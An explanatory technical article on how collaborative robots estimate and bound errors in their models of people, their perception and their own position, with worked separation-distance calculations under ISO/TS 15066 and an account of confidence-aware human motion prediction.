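# How robots judge when their models of people, their perception and their state estimates are unreliable

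## What a robot has to know about its own errors

Robots that work close to people choose their movements based on estimates of what a person will do next, where the person's body is now, and where the robot itself is. Industry has mostly avoided relying on such estimates of people. Under the standard ISO 10218-1, a robot can stop whenever someone enters a predefined zone, and less restrictive schemes assume that a person may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) call both approaches highly conservative in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, and at a shared workbench they leave the robot standing still much of the time. Learned models of human movement and camera-based tracking let a robot come closer and keep working, but they can fail badly without outward signs. A robot that uses them needs self-assessment,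 which is a running estimate of how far it can rely on its own models, perception and state estimates.

### Three failures at one workbench

A mobile robot arm might bring parts to a worker's bench while two cameras above the bench film the worker. Software uses the images to calculate the three-dimensional positions of the worker's joints. From the recent positions, the robot predicts what the worker will do, using a rule called a human model. The robot also keeps a state estimate, the values it computes for its own position, motion and condition. For a robot on a flat floor, the main part of this estimate is the pose, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as (x, y, θ), where x and y are the position coordinates and θ is the heading angle.

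Suppose a robot's model of a worker includes two possible destinations, a parts bin on the left and another on the right. The worker steps around spilled coffee that isn't on the robot's map, and neither destination explains the detour. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested this case in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people, including some around a spill missing from the robot's model, and replayed the walks against a simulated quadcopter. When its confidence in the human model was fixed at a high value, the quadcopter held its course and came dangerously close to the person.

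Perception can also fail. The worker reaches behind a carton and the forearm disappears from both views, but the software still outputs a wrist position, which is 12 centimetres from the real one. The human model may be adequate here, but its predictions start from the wrong wrist position.

A robot's cameras and its model of the person can both be right while its estimate of its own position is wrong, for example because a wheel slipped on spilled coffee. In the extreme case, known as the kidnapped robot problem, something moves a robot that was tracking its pose successfully to an unknown location, and neither its sensors nor its localisation software detects the move. Much smaller errors matter when a robot works at a bench. A heading error of 2 degrees puts a gripper extended 80 centimetres from the base almost 3 centimetres out of position.

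All these failures can lead to the same near miss, but fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a third camera would show the hidden forearm, but the robot's model of the person would still leave out the puddle.

### How one error feeds the next

In a working robot, one failure usually causes others. For example, a knock might turn a camera mount by 2 degrees. At a distance of 2 metres, the camera's line of sight is then off by 7 centimetres, and the software could place a worker's hand further from the robot's path than it really is. The planner would then calculate from that position that the clearance is sufficient. A safety monitor that recomputes the clearance from the same camera data would get the same wrong answer and approve the motion, because it checks the calculation but not the data.

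Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe how an upstream error changes the inputs, internal states or decisions that later stages depend on. In one example they give, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

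Errors can also grow when a robot computes other quantities from its measurements. Some motion predictors need the acceleration of a joint, which they compute from three consecutive frames as (q_t − 2q_{t−1} + q_{t−2})/Δt², where q is the position and Δt the time between frames. If the position errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the acceleration error has standard deviation √6·σ/Δt². At 25 frames a second, an unremarkable σ of 5 millimetres produces an acceleration error of about 7.7 metres per second squared, more than three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. Zhang and Cui (2026) describe this amplification in *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, a short proposal without new experiments. They add that researchers train and score motion predictors on clean motion-capture recordings. Accuracy figures from such tests overstate how well the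 predictors would work on a robot that has only its cameras. For the same reason, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, calls for evaluations of predictors to include the tracking and detection errors that reach them.

### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

The uncertainty about the forearm behind the carton is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation. Several wrist positions fit the images equally well, and training on a thousand more images with the same occlusion would not help the robot choose between them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring something extra can reduce this kind of uncertainty, although textbooks often call it irreducible. Here the third camera provides the extra measurement.

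Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned. For example, a worker may kneel to pick up a screw in good light with every limb in view, but the model's training data contained hardly any kneeling people. More data of that kind would reduce the uncertainty. Zhang and Cui tested KNOWN, a network that reconstructs the body from an image and outputs both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its mean joint error was 70.3 millimetres on the test images with high epistemic uncertainty, against 55.9 over all test images, even after a training stage aimed at such cases. High epistemic uncertainty does indicate harder inputs, but a 26% difference in mean error doesn't cleanly separate good estimates from bad ones.

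A common formula splits the total uncertainty of a prediction, measured as entropy, into two parts:

H[p(z)] = E_θ H[p(z|θ)] + (the remainder)

Here z is the quantity to predict and θ stands for the candidate models that the training data leave open. The expected entropy within each candidate counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which measures how far the candidates disagree, counts as epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that machine-learning researchers have used both words for several conflicting quantities. In an example adapted from *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, two candidate networks remain. One predicts with certainty that the hidden hand is to the left of the carton, and the other that it is to the right. The formula gives the maximum epistemic uncertainty, one bit. A rival definition, based on how many candidates are still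 in play, gives a value close to zero because only two are left. An "epistemic uncertainty" on a data sheet therefore means little unless the manufacturer states the formula.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which a model was trained or calibrated, such as an image of a worker in a bulky reflective coat when the data included no such clothing. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that the field has no agreed precise definition. They distinguish a shift in overall conditions, such as a move to night work that alters every image, from the narrower question of which inputs a particular model can handle. A model can fail on a rare input, such as a kneeling worker, even when conditions have not shifted. Its epistemic uncertainty is not guaranteed to be high on unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues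 note that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on OOD data, and Thumm and colleagues observe that on unfamiliar poses the error tends to grow more than the model's predicted uncertainty.

Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error rates. If a robot gives a 90% probability to the left bin on 200 occasions and the worker goes there on 140 of them, the observed rate is 70% and the robot is overconfident. Coverage applies the same idea to regions of space. It is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the predicted set. Thumm and colleagues built sets that should have contained each joint of a person's body 99.99% of the time. When they assumed that the errors followed a Gaussian distribution with the network's predicted covariances, the sets missed 0.68% of the joint positions, 68 times the intended rate. Conformal prediction, which resizes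 the sets using errors from held-out data, reduced the misses to 0.016%, still slightly above the 0.01% target. Both figures are averages over test recordings, so they don't show how often the sets would miss in a particular situation, such as when a worker wears a reflective coat.

### Certain and wrong

The puddle is an example of misspecification, a deeper problem than poor calibration. The true explanation is not among the hypotheses the model can represent, and the usual probabilistic methods do not detect this.

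A robot can become almost certain of a hypothesis that fits its observations badly if its other hypotheses fit worse. For example, a robot might consider only two destinations for a worker, the left bin and the right bin, and start with even odds. It assumes that each step goes leftward with probability 0.9 if the worker is heading for the left bin and 0.1 if the worker is heading for the right bin. The worker is actually walking to a tool rack that the model does not contain, and takes 12 steps leftward and 8 rightward. Each leftward step multiplies the odds for the left bin by 9 and each rightward step divides them by 9, so the odds end at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The robot therefore assigns the left bin a probability of 99.98%. Yet a worker heading there would take 8 or more of 20 steps rightward only about once in 2,400 walks.

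The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with each other, and the left bin explains the walk far better than the right bin. The probabilities of the hypotheses on the list must add up to one, so a terrible explanation gets nearly all of the probability if its only rival is worse. More evidence does not help, because after 100 steps in the same proportion the odds exceed 10¹⁹ to 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that an agent who considers two possibilities when a third is true becomes certain, in the limit, of the one whose predictions are closer to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true probabilities to the predicted ones. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a corresponding result for much larger families of hypotheses.

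Keeping a full probability distribution, often recommended as a more cautious alternative to a single best guess, therefore does not protect a robot against a missing hypothesis. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. To check this, a robot has to measure how well even its best hypothesis fits, using a number like the once-in-2,400 figure rather than the 99.98%. Model confidence, written β, is such a number, and the robot infers it as it observes the person's recent actions.

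Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. No list is complete, and Bobu and colleagues concede that a richer one makes misspecification easier to mistake for noise, because something on the list will explain almost any short stretch of behaviour. This can happen even with two bins. If the worker had taken 17 steps left and 3 right on the way to the rack, the walk would have looked ordinary, since about a third of genuine walks to the left bin are at least that mixed.

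The same thing happens inside a state estimator. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) flew a drone fast enough to blur its camera images, and towards surfaces without visual features, while an estimator combined the camera with an inertial sensor. Along two of the three axes, the position error exceeded the estimator's reported bounds of three standard deviations. This is partly because engineers tune the assumed sensor noise for good performance rather than to match the sensor's actual noise. The other part is misspecification. The estimator also solves for the inertial sensor's biases, which are small offsets in its readings, and when an unmodelled disturbance arrives it can adjust those biases to account for the discrepancy. The residuals then stay small and the covariance looks normal while the pose is wrong. The flight was designed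 to provoke these failures, so it shows that the reported bounds can fail but not how often they do.

### Why planning makes it worse

A planner that picks the path with the best predicted outcome tends to select predictions that are too optimistic. Suppose the robot compares 100 paths to the bench, all of which would actually leave 40 centimetres between gripper and worker. Its predictions of this clearance are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The planner picks the path with the largest predicted clearance. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen path has a predicted clearance of about 52 centimetres but an actual clearance of 40. With 1,000 candidate paths, the predicted clearance rises to about 56 centimetres.

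Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* using world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's camera would show after a given series of actions. Their planner draws 300 candidate action sequences per round, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next round near those. On 148 simulated problems of steering through a door between two rooms, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In 61 of these problems, they could compare a failing final plan with an earlier one that had worked, and the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost.

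The model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than a coin toss, and several standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs did little better. When actions were restricted to the range in the training data, the planner still later lost 37% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%. Many of the bad plans must therefore combine ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicts. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes such failures to a search that is not restricted to behaviour seen in training, and to small errors that accumulate as the planner runs the model forward.

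The effect is not universal. Six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. Faulty position labels in the training data also affected the door task. The tests all took place in simulation, without people. However, the selection effect requires only a search and an imperfect model, both of which the robot at the bench has.

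A limit on the collision probability does not remove the danger, because that probability is computed from the human model. Fisac and colleagues had their planner reject motions with a collision probability above 1%. If the model predicts with near certainty that the worker will go to the left bin, the planner still treats the space in front of the tool rack as free and can route the robot through it. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) warns that a robot can likewise plan unsafe motions with full confidence when a learned predictor fails.

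### The order of work

The builder of such a robot first has to decide how much error it can tolerate. An error of 3 centimetres is negligible when the gripper is 2 metres from the worker but may be critical when it passes 10 centimetres from a wrist. The builder can then test the human model, the perception and the state estimate separately while the robot runs, since checking the model of the worker's walk will not reveal a slipped wheel. Calibration comes after these tests, because error bounds from past data hold only for inputs that resemble those data, and the tests are needed to catch inputs that do not.

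A robot can use bounds on its errors to decide whether to act. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this. For each action, the robot predicts a lower bound on its smallest safety margin, set so that the real margin falls below the bound in at most a fraction α of validation trials. It acts only if the bound is positive, and otherwise switches to a fallback prepared in advance, such as a verified stop. Suppose the robot expects 15 centimetres of clearance beyond the required distance, and the lower bound is 4 centimetres. The robot proceeds. If a person's forearm then disappears behind a carton, the expected clearance may still be 15 centimetres, but the bound drops to −3 centimetres and the robot stops.

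The last step is to show that the whole system, including its fallback, is safe enough. Machine safety standards state this requirement as PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which collaborative robots commonly have to keep below one in a million.

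## Working out how much error the safety distance allows

A robot can tolerate an error in its estimates as long as it would still stop before reaching the person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, turns this into a calculation. It covers speed and separation monitoring, a mode in which the robot may move near people only while it keeps a protective separation distance, S_p, from them. If the gap shrinks below S_p, the robot stops. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula:

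S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C is the distance that a hand or another body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

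A robot's estimates of its own errors enter the formula most directly through Z_d, the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r, the uncertainty in the robot's. When Svarny and colleagues applied the formula to an industrial arm watched by a depth camera, they set Z_r to 0.1 millimetres, the arm's repeatability, and Z_d to zero. That Z_r suits an arm on a fixed table, but a mobile base with a heading error of 2 degrees would need almost 3 centimetres at the gripper. A Z_d of zero is harder to justify, because the estimated wrist position can be off by 12 centimetres when a carton hides the forearm. They did add 11 to 21 centimetres for each pair of tracked points on robot and person, but this allows for the bulk of the body around each point, not for errors in locating the point.

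ISO published a second edition of ISO 10218-2, part of its *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), in February 2025. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new edition includes the material of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* also reports this. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) adds that the revision refined the distance calculation. The paper still uses the principle of the 2016 specification, and it takes the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. The formula above therefore helps explain how errors add up, but a builder who needs certification should check every term and speed against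 the current editions.

### How an allowance goes out of date

If the person walks at a constant speed v_h and the robot moves at v_r and brakes at a constant rate a, the formula becomes:

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

T_r is the reaction time and T_s = v_r/a is the braking time. Yang and colleagues consider a hypothetical case where a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The last three terms add up to 0.33 metres. They then suppose that the reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, the braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared, and the sensing uncertainty rises by 0.10 metres.

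| Part of the distance | At commissioning | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.12 m | 1.75 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting, S_r | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| Intrusion and position uncertainty, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| Required separation, S_p | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |

A measured separation of 2.0 metres exceeds the old requirement by 10 centimetres but falls 86 centimetres short of the new one.

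Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 of the extra 0.956 metres, the longer reaction time for 0.156 and the sensing uncertainty for 0.10. Most of the braking share, 0.53 metres, is the distance the person walks during the extra third of a second the robot needs to stop. The first three terms of the safety distance now add up to 2.43 metres, so 2.0 metres would be too little even if the robot knew both positions perfectly.

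A builder who checks only position estimates can therefore miss the largest changes. Yang and colleagues list heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the things that change these values in use. The reaction time is the sum of delays in sensing, perception, model inference, communication and actuation, and a software update can lengthen any of them. In another of their hypothetical cases, new camera firmware raises a robot's 99th-percentile loop time from 72 to 128 milliseconds, but its task success stays at 96%, so monitoring the success rate would not reveal the slowdown. At the speeds in the table, the slowdown adds about 15 centimetres to the required separation.

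Improving position accuracy can also increase latency. Kianoush, Savazzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments*, combined radar, WiFi, infrared and a high-frequency radio camera to locate workers in a pilot plant, and treated the volume of sensor data, the accuracy and the latency as a single trade-off. In the formula, when both parties move at the speeds in the table, each millisecond of delay adds 2.6 millimetres to the required separation. An extra sensor that reduces position uncertainty by 10 centimetres therefore shortens that separation only if it adds less than about 38 milliseconds of processing time.

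Yang and colleagues recompute the required distance during operation, using the longest plausible reaction time, the weakest plausible braking and the largest plausible position errors. The robot can also solve the equation for its own speed. In the degraded case, a separation of 2.0 metres would still allow it to move at about 0.62 metres per second instead of stopping.

Slow deterioration needs a warning well before the limit. If a quantity must stay below x_lim, the alarm level τ has to satisfy

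τ ≤ x_lim − ε − ρH

where ε is the measurement error, ρ the fastest rate of growth and H the time needed to respond. Suppose the position error must stay below 0.50 metres, grows by at most 2 centimetres a day, and maintenance takes up to a week to arrive. Ignoring measurement error, the alarm has to sound at 0.36 metres. If the error can grow by 8 centimetres a day, no alarm level is early enough for a weekly visit, and the builder has to arrange faster maintenance or restrict where the robot works. The rule does not help with sudden faults, such as a knocked camera.

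### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Suppose the robot overestimates its distance from a worker by 20 centimetres. If the protective distance is 1.90 metres and the robot measures 5 metres, the error hardly matters, because there are still nearly 3 metres to spare. If it measures 2.0 metres, it is actually 10 centimetres too close. If the gripper is reaching past a hand with a measured clearance of 15 centimetres, the same error can cause a collision.

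Under the commissioning figures, speed and separation monitoring would rule out that reach. Even a robot that barely moved would need 0.65 metres, because the worker can cover 0.32 metres during the robot's reaction time and the allowances add 0.33. Such close work usually relies on power and force limiting, which permits contact if the robot moves slowly enough to keep force and pressure within the limits for each part of the body. Svarny and colleagues combined the two modes. Their arm slowed from 1 to 0.42 metres per second when any tracked part of the person came near, but stopped only for the head, at 0.60 metres plus the allowance for body size. Under that rule, a 20-centimetre error in the head's position can affect whether the robot stops, while the same error for an elbow may have no effect.

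The safety distance also depends on what the robot is holding. Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann gave an earlier demonstration on a small humanoid in *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018). They set the stopping distance at 26 centimetres for a wrist and 36 for the nose, and added 10 centimetres to both when the robot simulated carrying a sharp tool. They chose the underlying thresholds arbitrarily, so the figures illustrate the principle and are not recommendations.

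Prediction errors are harder to judge because their effect depends on what the planner does with them. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure this effect using regret, which compares what the robot did with the best it could have done in hindsight:

Regret = max_a R(a, h) − R(â, h)

Here h is what the people actually did, â is the action the robot took, and R is the score the planner gives an action. In the driving tests, R combined progress, lane keeping, control effort and collisions. Even a large misprediction adds no regret if it doesn't change the robot's choice.

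Raw scores are hard to compare between situations. In one simulated scene, a car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would pull away, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic. The regrets were almost equal, 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace each score with a probability, P(a | h) = exp R(a, h) / Σ exp R(a′, h), where the sum runs over all candidate actions. The regret is then 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

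This ranking looks right, but the formula puts the collision higher because one alternative stood out more clearly from the rest, not because a crash is worse than a swerve. A score gap of 11 or more makes the chosen action tens of thousands of times less probable than the best one, so each result is almost exactly the probability of the best action. Adding near-duplicates of the best action to the candidates would therefore lower the result.

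For the main test, they ran a learned predictor and a standard planner through 96 simulated traffic scenes of 20 seconds each. They then picked the 20 worst scenes by regret and the 20 worst by average displacement error, the usual measure of how far predicted paths are from the real ones. The lists overlapped by only 35%. One scene had a high displacement error mainly because the predictor kept predicting that a distant car would change lanes, which made no difference to the robot. The two versions of regret agreed on 95% of their scenes, so the conversion to probabilities mattered little in practice.

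They also retrained the predictor on different sets of 20 scenes and tested it on held-out scenes. On the three held-out scenes with high regret, the collision cost fell from 10.8 to 7.2 after training on random scenes and to 3.8 after training on high-regret scenes. The displacement error of the best retrained predictors differed by only 9% between these two training sets, so a small gain in accuracy came with about half the collision cost. However, three scenes is a very small test set, and regret fell by 53% with both training sets. Training on all 76 available scenes also reduced the collision cost more than either set of 20 did, to 1.2.

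In a trial with a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian, regret was 0.31 when a misprediction led to a near-collision and 0.05 when one did no harm. These figures come from individual encounters. Nakamura and colleagues leave collaborative manipulation to future work.

A builder could use regret to decide which prediction errors in recorded near misses to fix first. Regret can't warn the robot in time, because calculating it requires knowing what the person did next. Tracking errors in the recording will distort it, and the calculation assumes that the person would have moved the same way if the robot had acted differently. Low regret can also be luck, because a wrong prediction that was harmless once may cause a collision when the worker stands somewhere else. Pagliarani and colleagues (2026) later proposed that the robot act only if a lower bound on the predicted safety margin is positive.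 Their test is also based on the consequences of errors, but it is done before the robot moves.

### The price of a fixed worst case

ISO/TS 15066 lets the builder either recalculate S_p continuously or fix it once for the worst case. If the builder of the robot in the table fixed S_p at 2.86 metres, a circular zone around the robot would take up about 26 square metres instead of 11.

Simple sensors also increase the safety distance. A scanner that only detects whether someone has entered a zone does not track the robot arm's position, so the zone has to include the arm's full reach. In Svarny and colleagues' setup, this raised the stopping distance from 1.17 to 1.97 metres before allowances for body size. The arm finished their mock pick-and-place task sooner when the system measured distances between individual parts of the robot and the person, slowed the arm first and stopped it only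 if necessary.

A large zone also wastes time, because people who are only passing by stop the robot. A smaller zone avoids some of these stops but usually forces the robot to move more slowly. Slowing the robot in the table from 1 to 0.8 metres per second would reduce the distance it needs from 1.90 to 1.61 metres. In two working factory cells, Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts, replayed those paths against each permissible zone, and chose the zone that lost the least time to stops and slow movement combined. In one cell, the proposed safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, a figure they call indicative because the sample is so small. They also cite Scalera and colleagues, whose controller continuously adjusted the zones and cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation.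 That result assumed idealised perception, so the saving in a factory should be smaller.

Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company willing to try their system. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. They allowed the camera only because it could not control the robot, so its mistakes could make a recommendation wrong but not disable the installed protection.

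This caution is sound because an engineer can test a fixed zone once, with a certified scanner and a measured stopping distance. If a camera and a neural network can shorten the distance while the robot runs, they become part of the safety function and must meet its limits on dangerous failures. But a fixed zone is reliable only if the robot still reacts and brakes as quickly as it did when tested, and both can get slower even if the scanner stays in place.

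Self-assessment can help here without certification resting entirely on it, provided that it can only lengthen the safety distance or slow the robot. The robot in the table could keep its tested minimum of 1.90 metres and extend it to 2.86 metres when it detects weaker braking. If the detection failed, the robot would be as safe as it was with the fixed zone alone.

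## Checking a model of human movement while the robot runs

A robot can check its model of a person by comparing each move the person makes with the model's predictions. For this to work, the model has to assign a nonzero probability to every possible move, including those that make little sense. If the person made a move that the model had assigned zero probability, the robot could not calculate how badly the model fits.

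### A model that leaves room for surprises

The noisily rational model meets this requirement. It assumes that people mostly choose moves that bring them closer to their goal, and that they choose a move less often the worse it is:

P(u | x; β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

Here x is the person's position, u is the move, and the sum runs over all available moves u′. Q(x, u) measures how well the move serves the goal. Fisac and colleagues set it to minus the sum of the step's length and the distance left after it, so shorter routes score higher. Suppose a person walks towards a distant goal in one-metre steps. A step forward shortens the remaining distance by a metre, a step to the side leaves it almost unchanged, and a step back adds a metre. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the scores can be written as 0 for a step forward, −1 for a step to either side and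 −2 for a step back.

β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0 each of the four moves has a probability of 25%. At β = 1 the step forward has 53%, and at β = 5 it has 98.7%. The model has its roots in econometrics and mathematical psychology, and β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient. On that reading, a low value describes someone who chooses badly.

Fisac and colleagues proposed reading β as confidence in the model rather than as the person's rationality. The detour around the unmapped coffee spill, for example, is sensible and looks irrational only under the robot's model. The formula stays the same, but confidence in a model can change within seconds, whereas a person's rationality would be fairly stable. The model may describe a walk well until the person reaches the spill, badly for the next two metres, and well again after that.

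The effect of a given β depends on the system's scores and step length. If the robot checked the same walk every 10 centimetres instead of every metre, the score differences would shrink tenfold, and β = 5 would give the step forward a probability of only 39%. A builder therefore can't copy β from a published system without also copying its scores and step length.

### What one sideways step does

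The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a probability b(β) for each of several candidate values. After every observed move it updates them with Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

The update has to be fast, which rules out a fine grid of values. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Bajcsy (2022) used five in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation that develops the method further.

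Suppose the robot considers three values and assigns the highest a probability of 90%, because the person has walked predictably so far. The person then steps to the left.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a step left under this β | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Product of the two | 0.0125 | 0.0098 | 0.0060 |
| Probability after the step | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

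A single step cuts the probability of the highest value from 90% to 21%, because that value had made the step so unlikely.

The robot forecasts the person's next move by averaging the predictions from the three values of β, weighted by their probabilities. Before the sideways step, the forecast was 93% for a step forward, about 3% for a step to each side and 1.5% for a step back. Afterwards it is 52% forward, 18% to each side and 12% back. To look further ahead, the robot calculates where each possible move would take the person, repeats the calculation from each of those places, and averages the results over β. The probability that the next three steps all go straight ahead falls from 87% to 27%. The robot now has to allow for the person being in many more places, so it leaves more room.

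### Forgetting old evidence

Without a correction, the robot would be slow to notice a change after a long predictable walk. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the three values of β and sees the person take 20 steps forward. The odds of β = 5 against β = 1 are then above 200,000 to 1, and the person has to take four sideways steps before the probability of β = 5 drops below one half.

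Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations. Bajcsy writes this smoothing as

b(β) ← (1 − ε) b(β) + ε b₀(β)

where b₀ is the starting distribution and ε is the probability that the person's behaviour has changed since the last observation. With ε = 0.05, the same 20 steps forward bring β = 5 to only about 94%, and a single sideways step then reduces it to 33%.

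The price is that the robot never becomes fully confident. In this example it continues to give each sideways step a probability of about 1.9%, however long the person walks straight, compared with 0.7% if it were certain that β is 5. A larger ε makes it react faster and also keeps it more cautious during ordinary walking. (One later passage in the dissertation recommends a small ε for a fast reaction, which contradicts the formula.)

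### Inferring the destination at the same time

A workbench usually has several places a person might be heading for. The robot can keep a joint probability b(β, g) for every combination of confidence β and goal g, and update all of them with the same rule.

This helps with the walk of 12 steps left and 8 right to the unmodelled tool rack, which left the robot 99.98% sure of the left bin. Suppose the robot also considers a low-confidence version of each bin hypothesis, in which steps to the left and right are equally likely, and all four hypotheses start out equally probable. The walk is 338 times as probable under either low-confidence hypothesis as under the confident left-bin one. The two low-confidence hypotheses end up with 99.85% of the probability, so the robot can tell that neither bin explains the walk, and the odds between the bins return to almost even.

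Low confidence serves here as a catch-all hypothesis, but it detects only walks that look strange. If the worker had taken 17 steps left and 3 right, the confident left-bin hypothesis would have kept about 99% of the probability, even though the worker was heading for the rack.

Joint inference is practical when the number of goals is small. For quantities with many possible values, Fisac and colleagues use a running estimate and update only β. Their quadcopter used a moving average of the person's walking speed. They also suggest re-estimating such quantities only when β drops, which saves computation while the model is working.

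### The test with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues replayed 16 walks in each of three settings against the simulated quadcopter. One version of the quadcopter inferred β, and two others used a fixed β of 10 (high confidence) or 0.05 (low confidence). They measured the quadcopter's closest distance to the person and its travel time. They present the results as box plots and give few numbers in the text.

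| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Walk around a spill missing from the model | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

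Inferring β kept the quadcopter further from the person in only one of the three settings. In the setting with the unknown goal, it saved time but did not increase the distance, although one might expect the largest safety gain there. When the model was right, inferring β did no harm.

The comparison favours the method somewhat, because the two fixed values of β are extremes. A fixed β of about 1 might have done nearly as well as the inferred one, but the experiment did not test one. The replayed people could not react to the quadcopter, which flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second. An infrared motion-capture system measured the walkers' positions about 235 times a second, far more precisely than the cameras above a workbench would. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person, but only as a demonstration. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time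 collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of this work, claims only that the planned paths are collision-free with the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

A later experiment, reported in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), used a real robot and an ordinary depth camera. The researchers replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples of the person's future path, computed in parallel on a graphics processor. A ten-step forecast for one person with ten possible goals took 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a plain version on an ordinary processor. The wheeled robot drove at up to 1.1 metres per second through a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, which it shared with five people in one test.

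The robot had several near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They do not say how many, and they did not run the robot with a fixed β for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run fast enough, but not that it makes the robot safer.

They also had the opposite problem when several people were in the room, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. In response, they gave fast movement a probability near zero for anyone the camera saw standing still. This frees up space, but it also narrows the forecast for a person who suddenly sets off from a standstill, which is one of the cases in which the robot most needs a wide forecast.

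### People who react to the robot

The model so far assumes that people ignore the robot. In practice, as Lu and colleagues observed, people make way for it or speed up to pass in front. A robot that doesn't expect these reactions will count them as failures of its model.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to two cars that react to each other. It models the encounter as a game in which one driver leads and the other follows. The leader picks a course of action knowing that the follower will adapt, and the follower picks the best response. The robot car does not know which role the human driver has taken, so it infers the role and β together, using three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the probability shifts to the lowest β.

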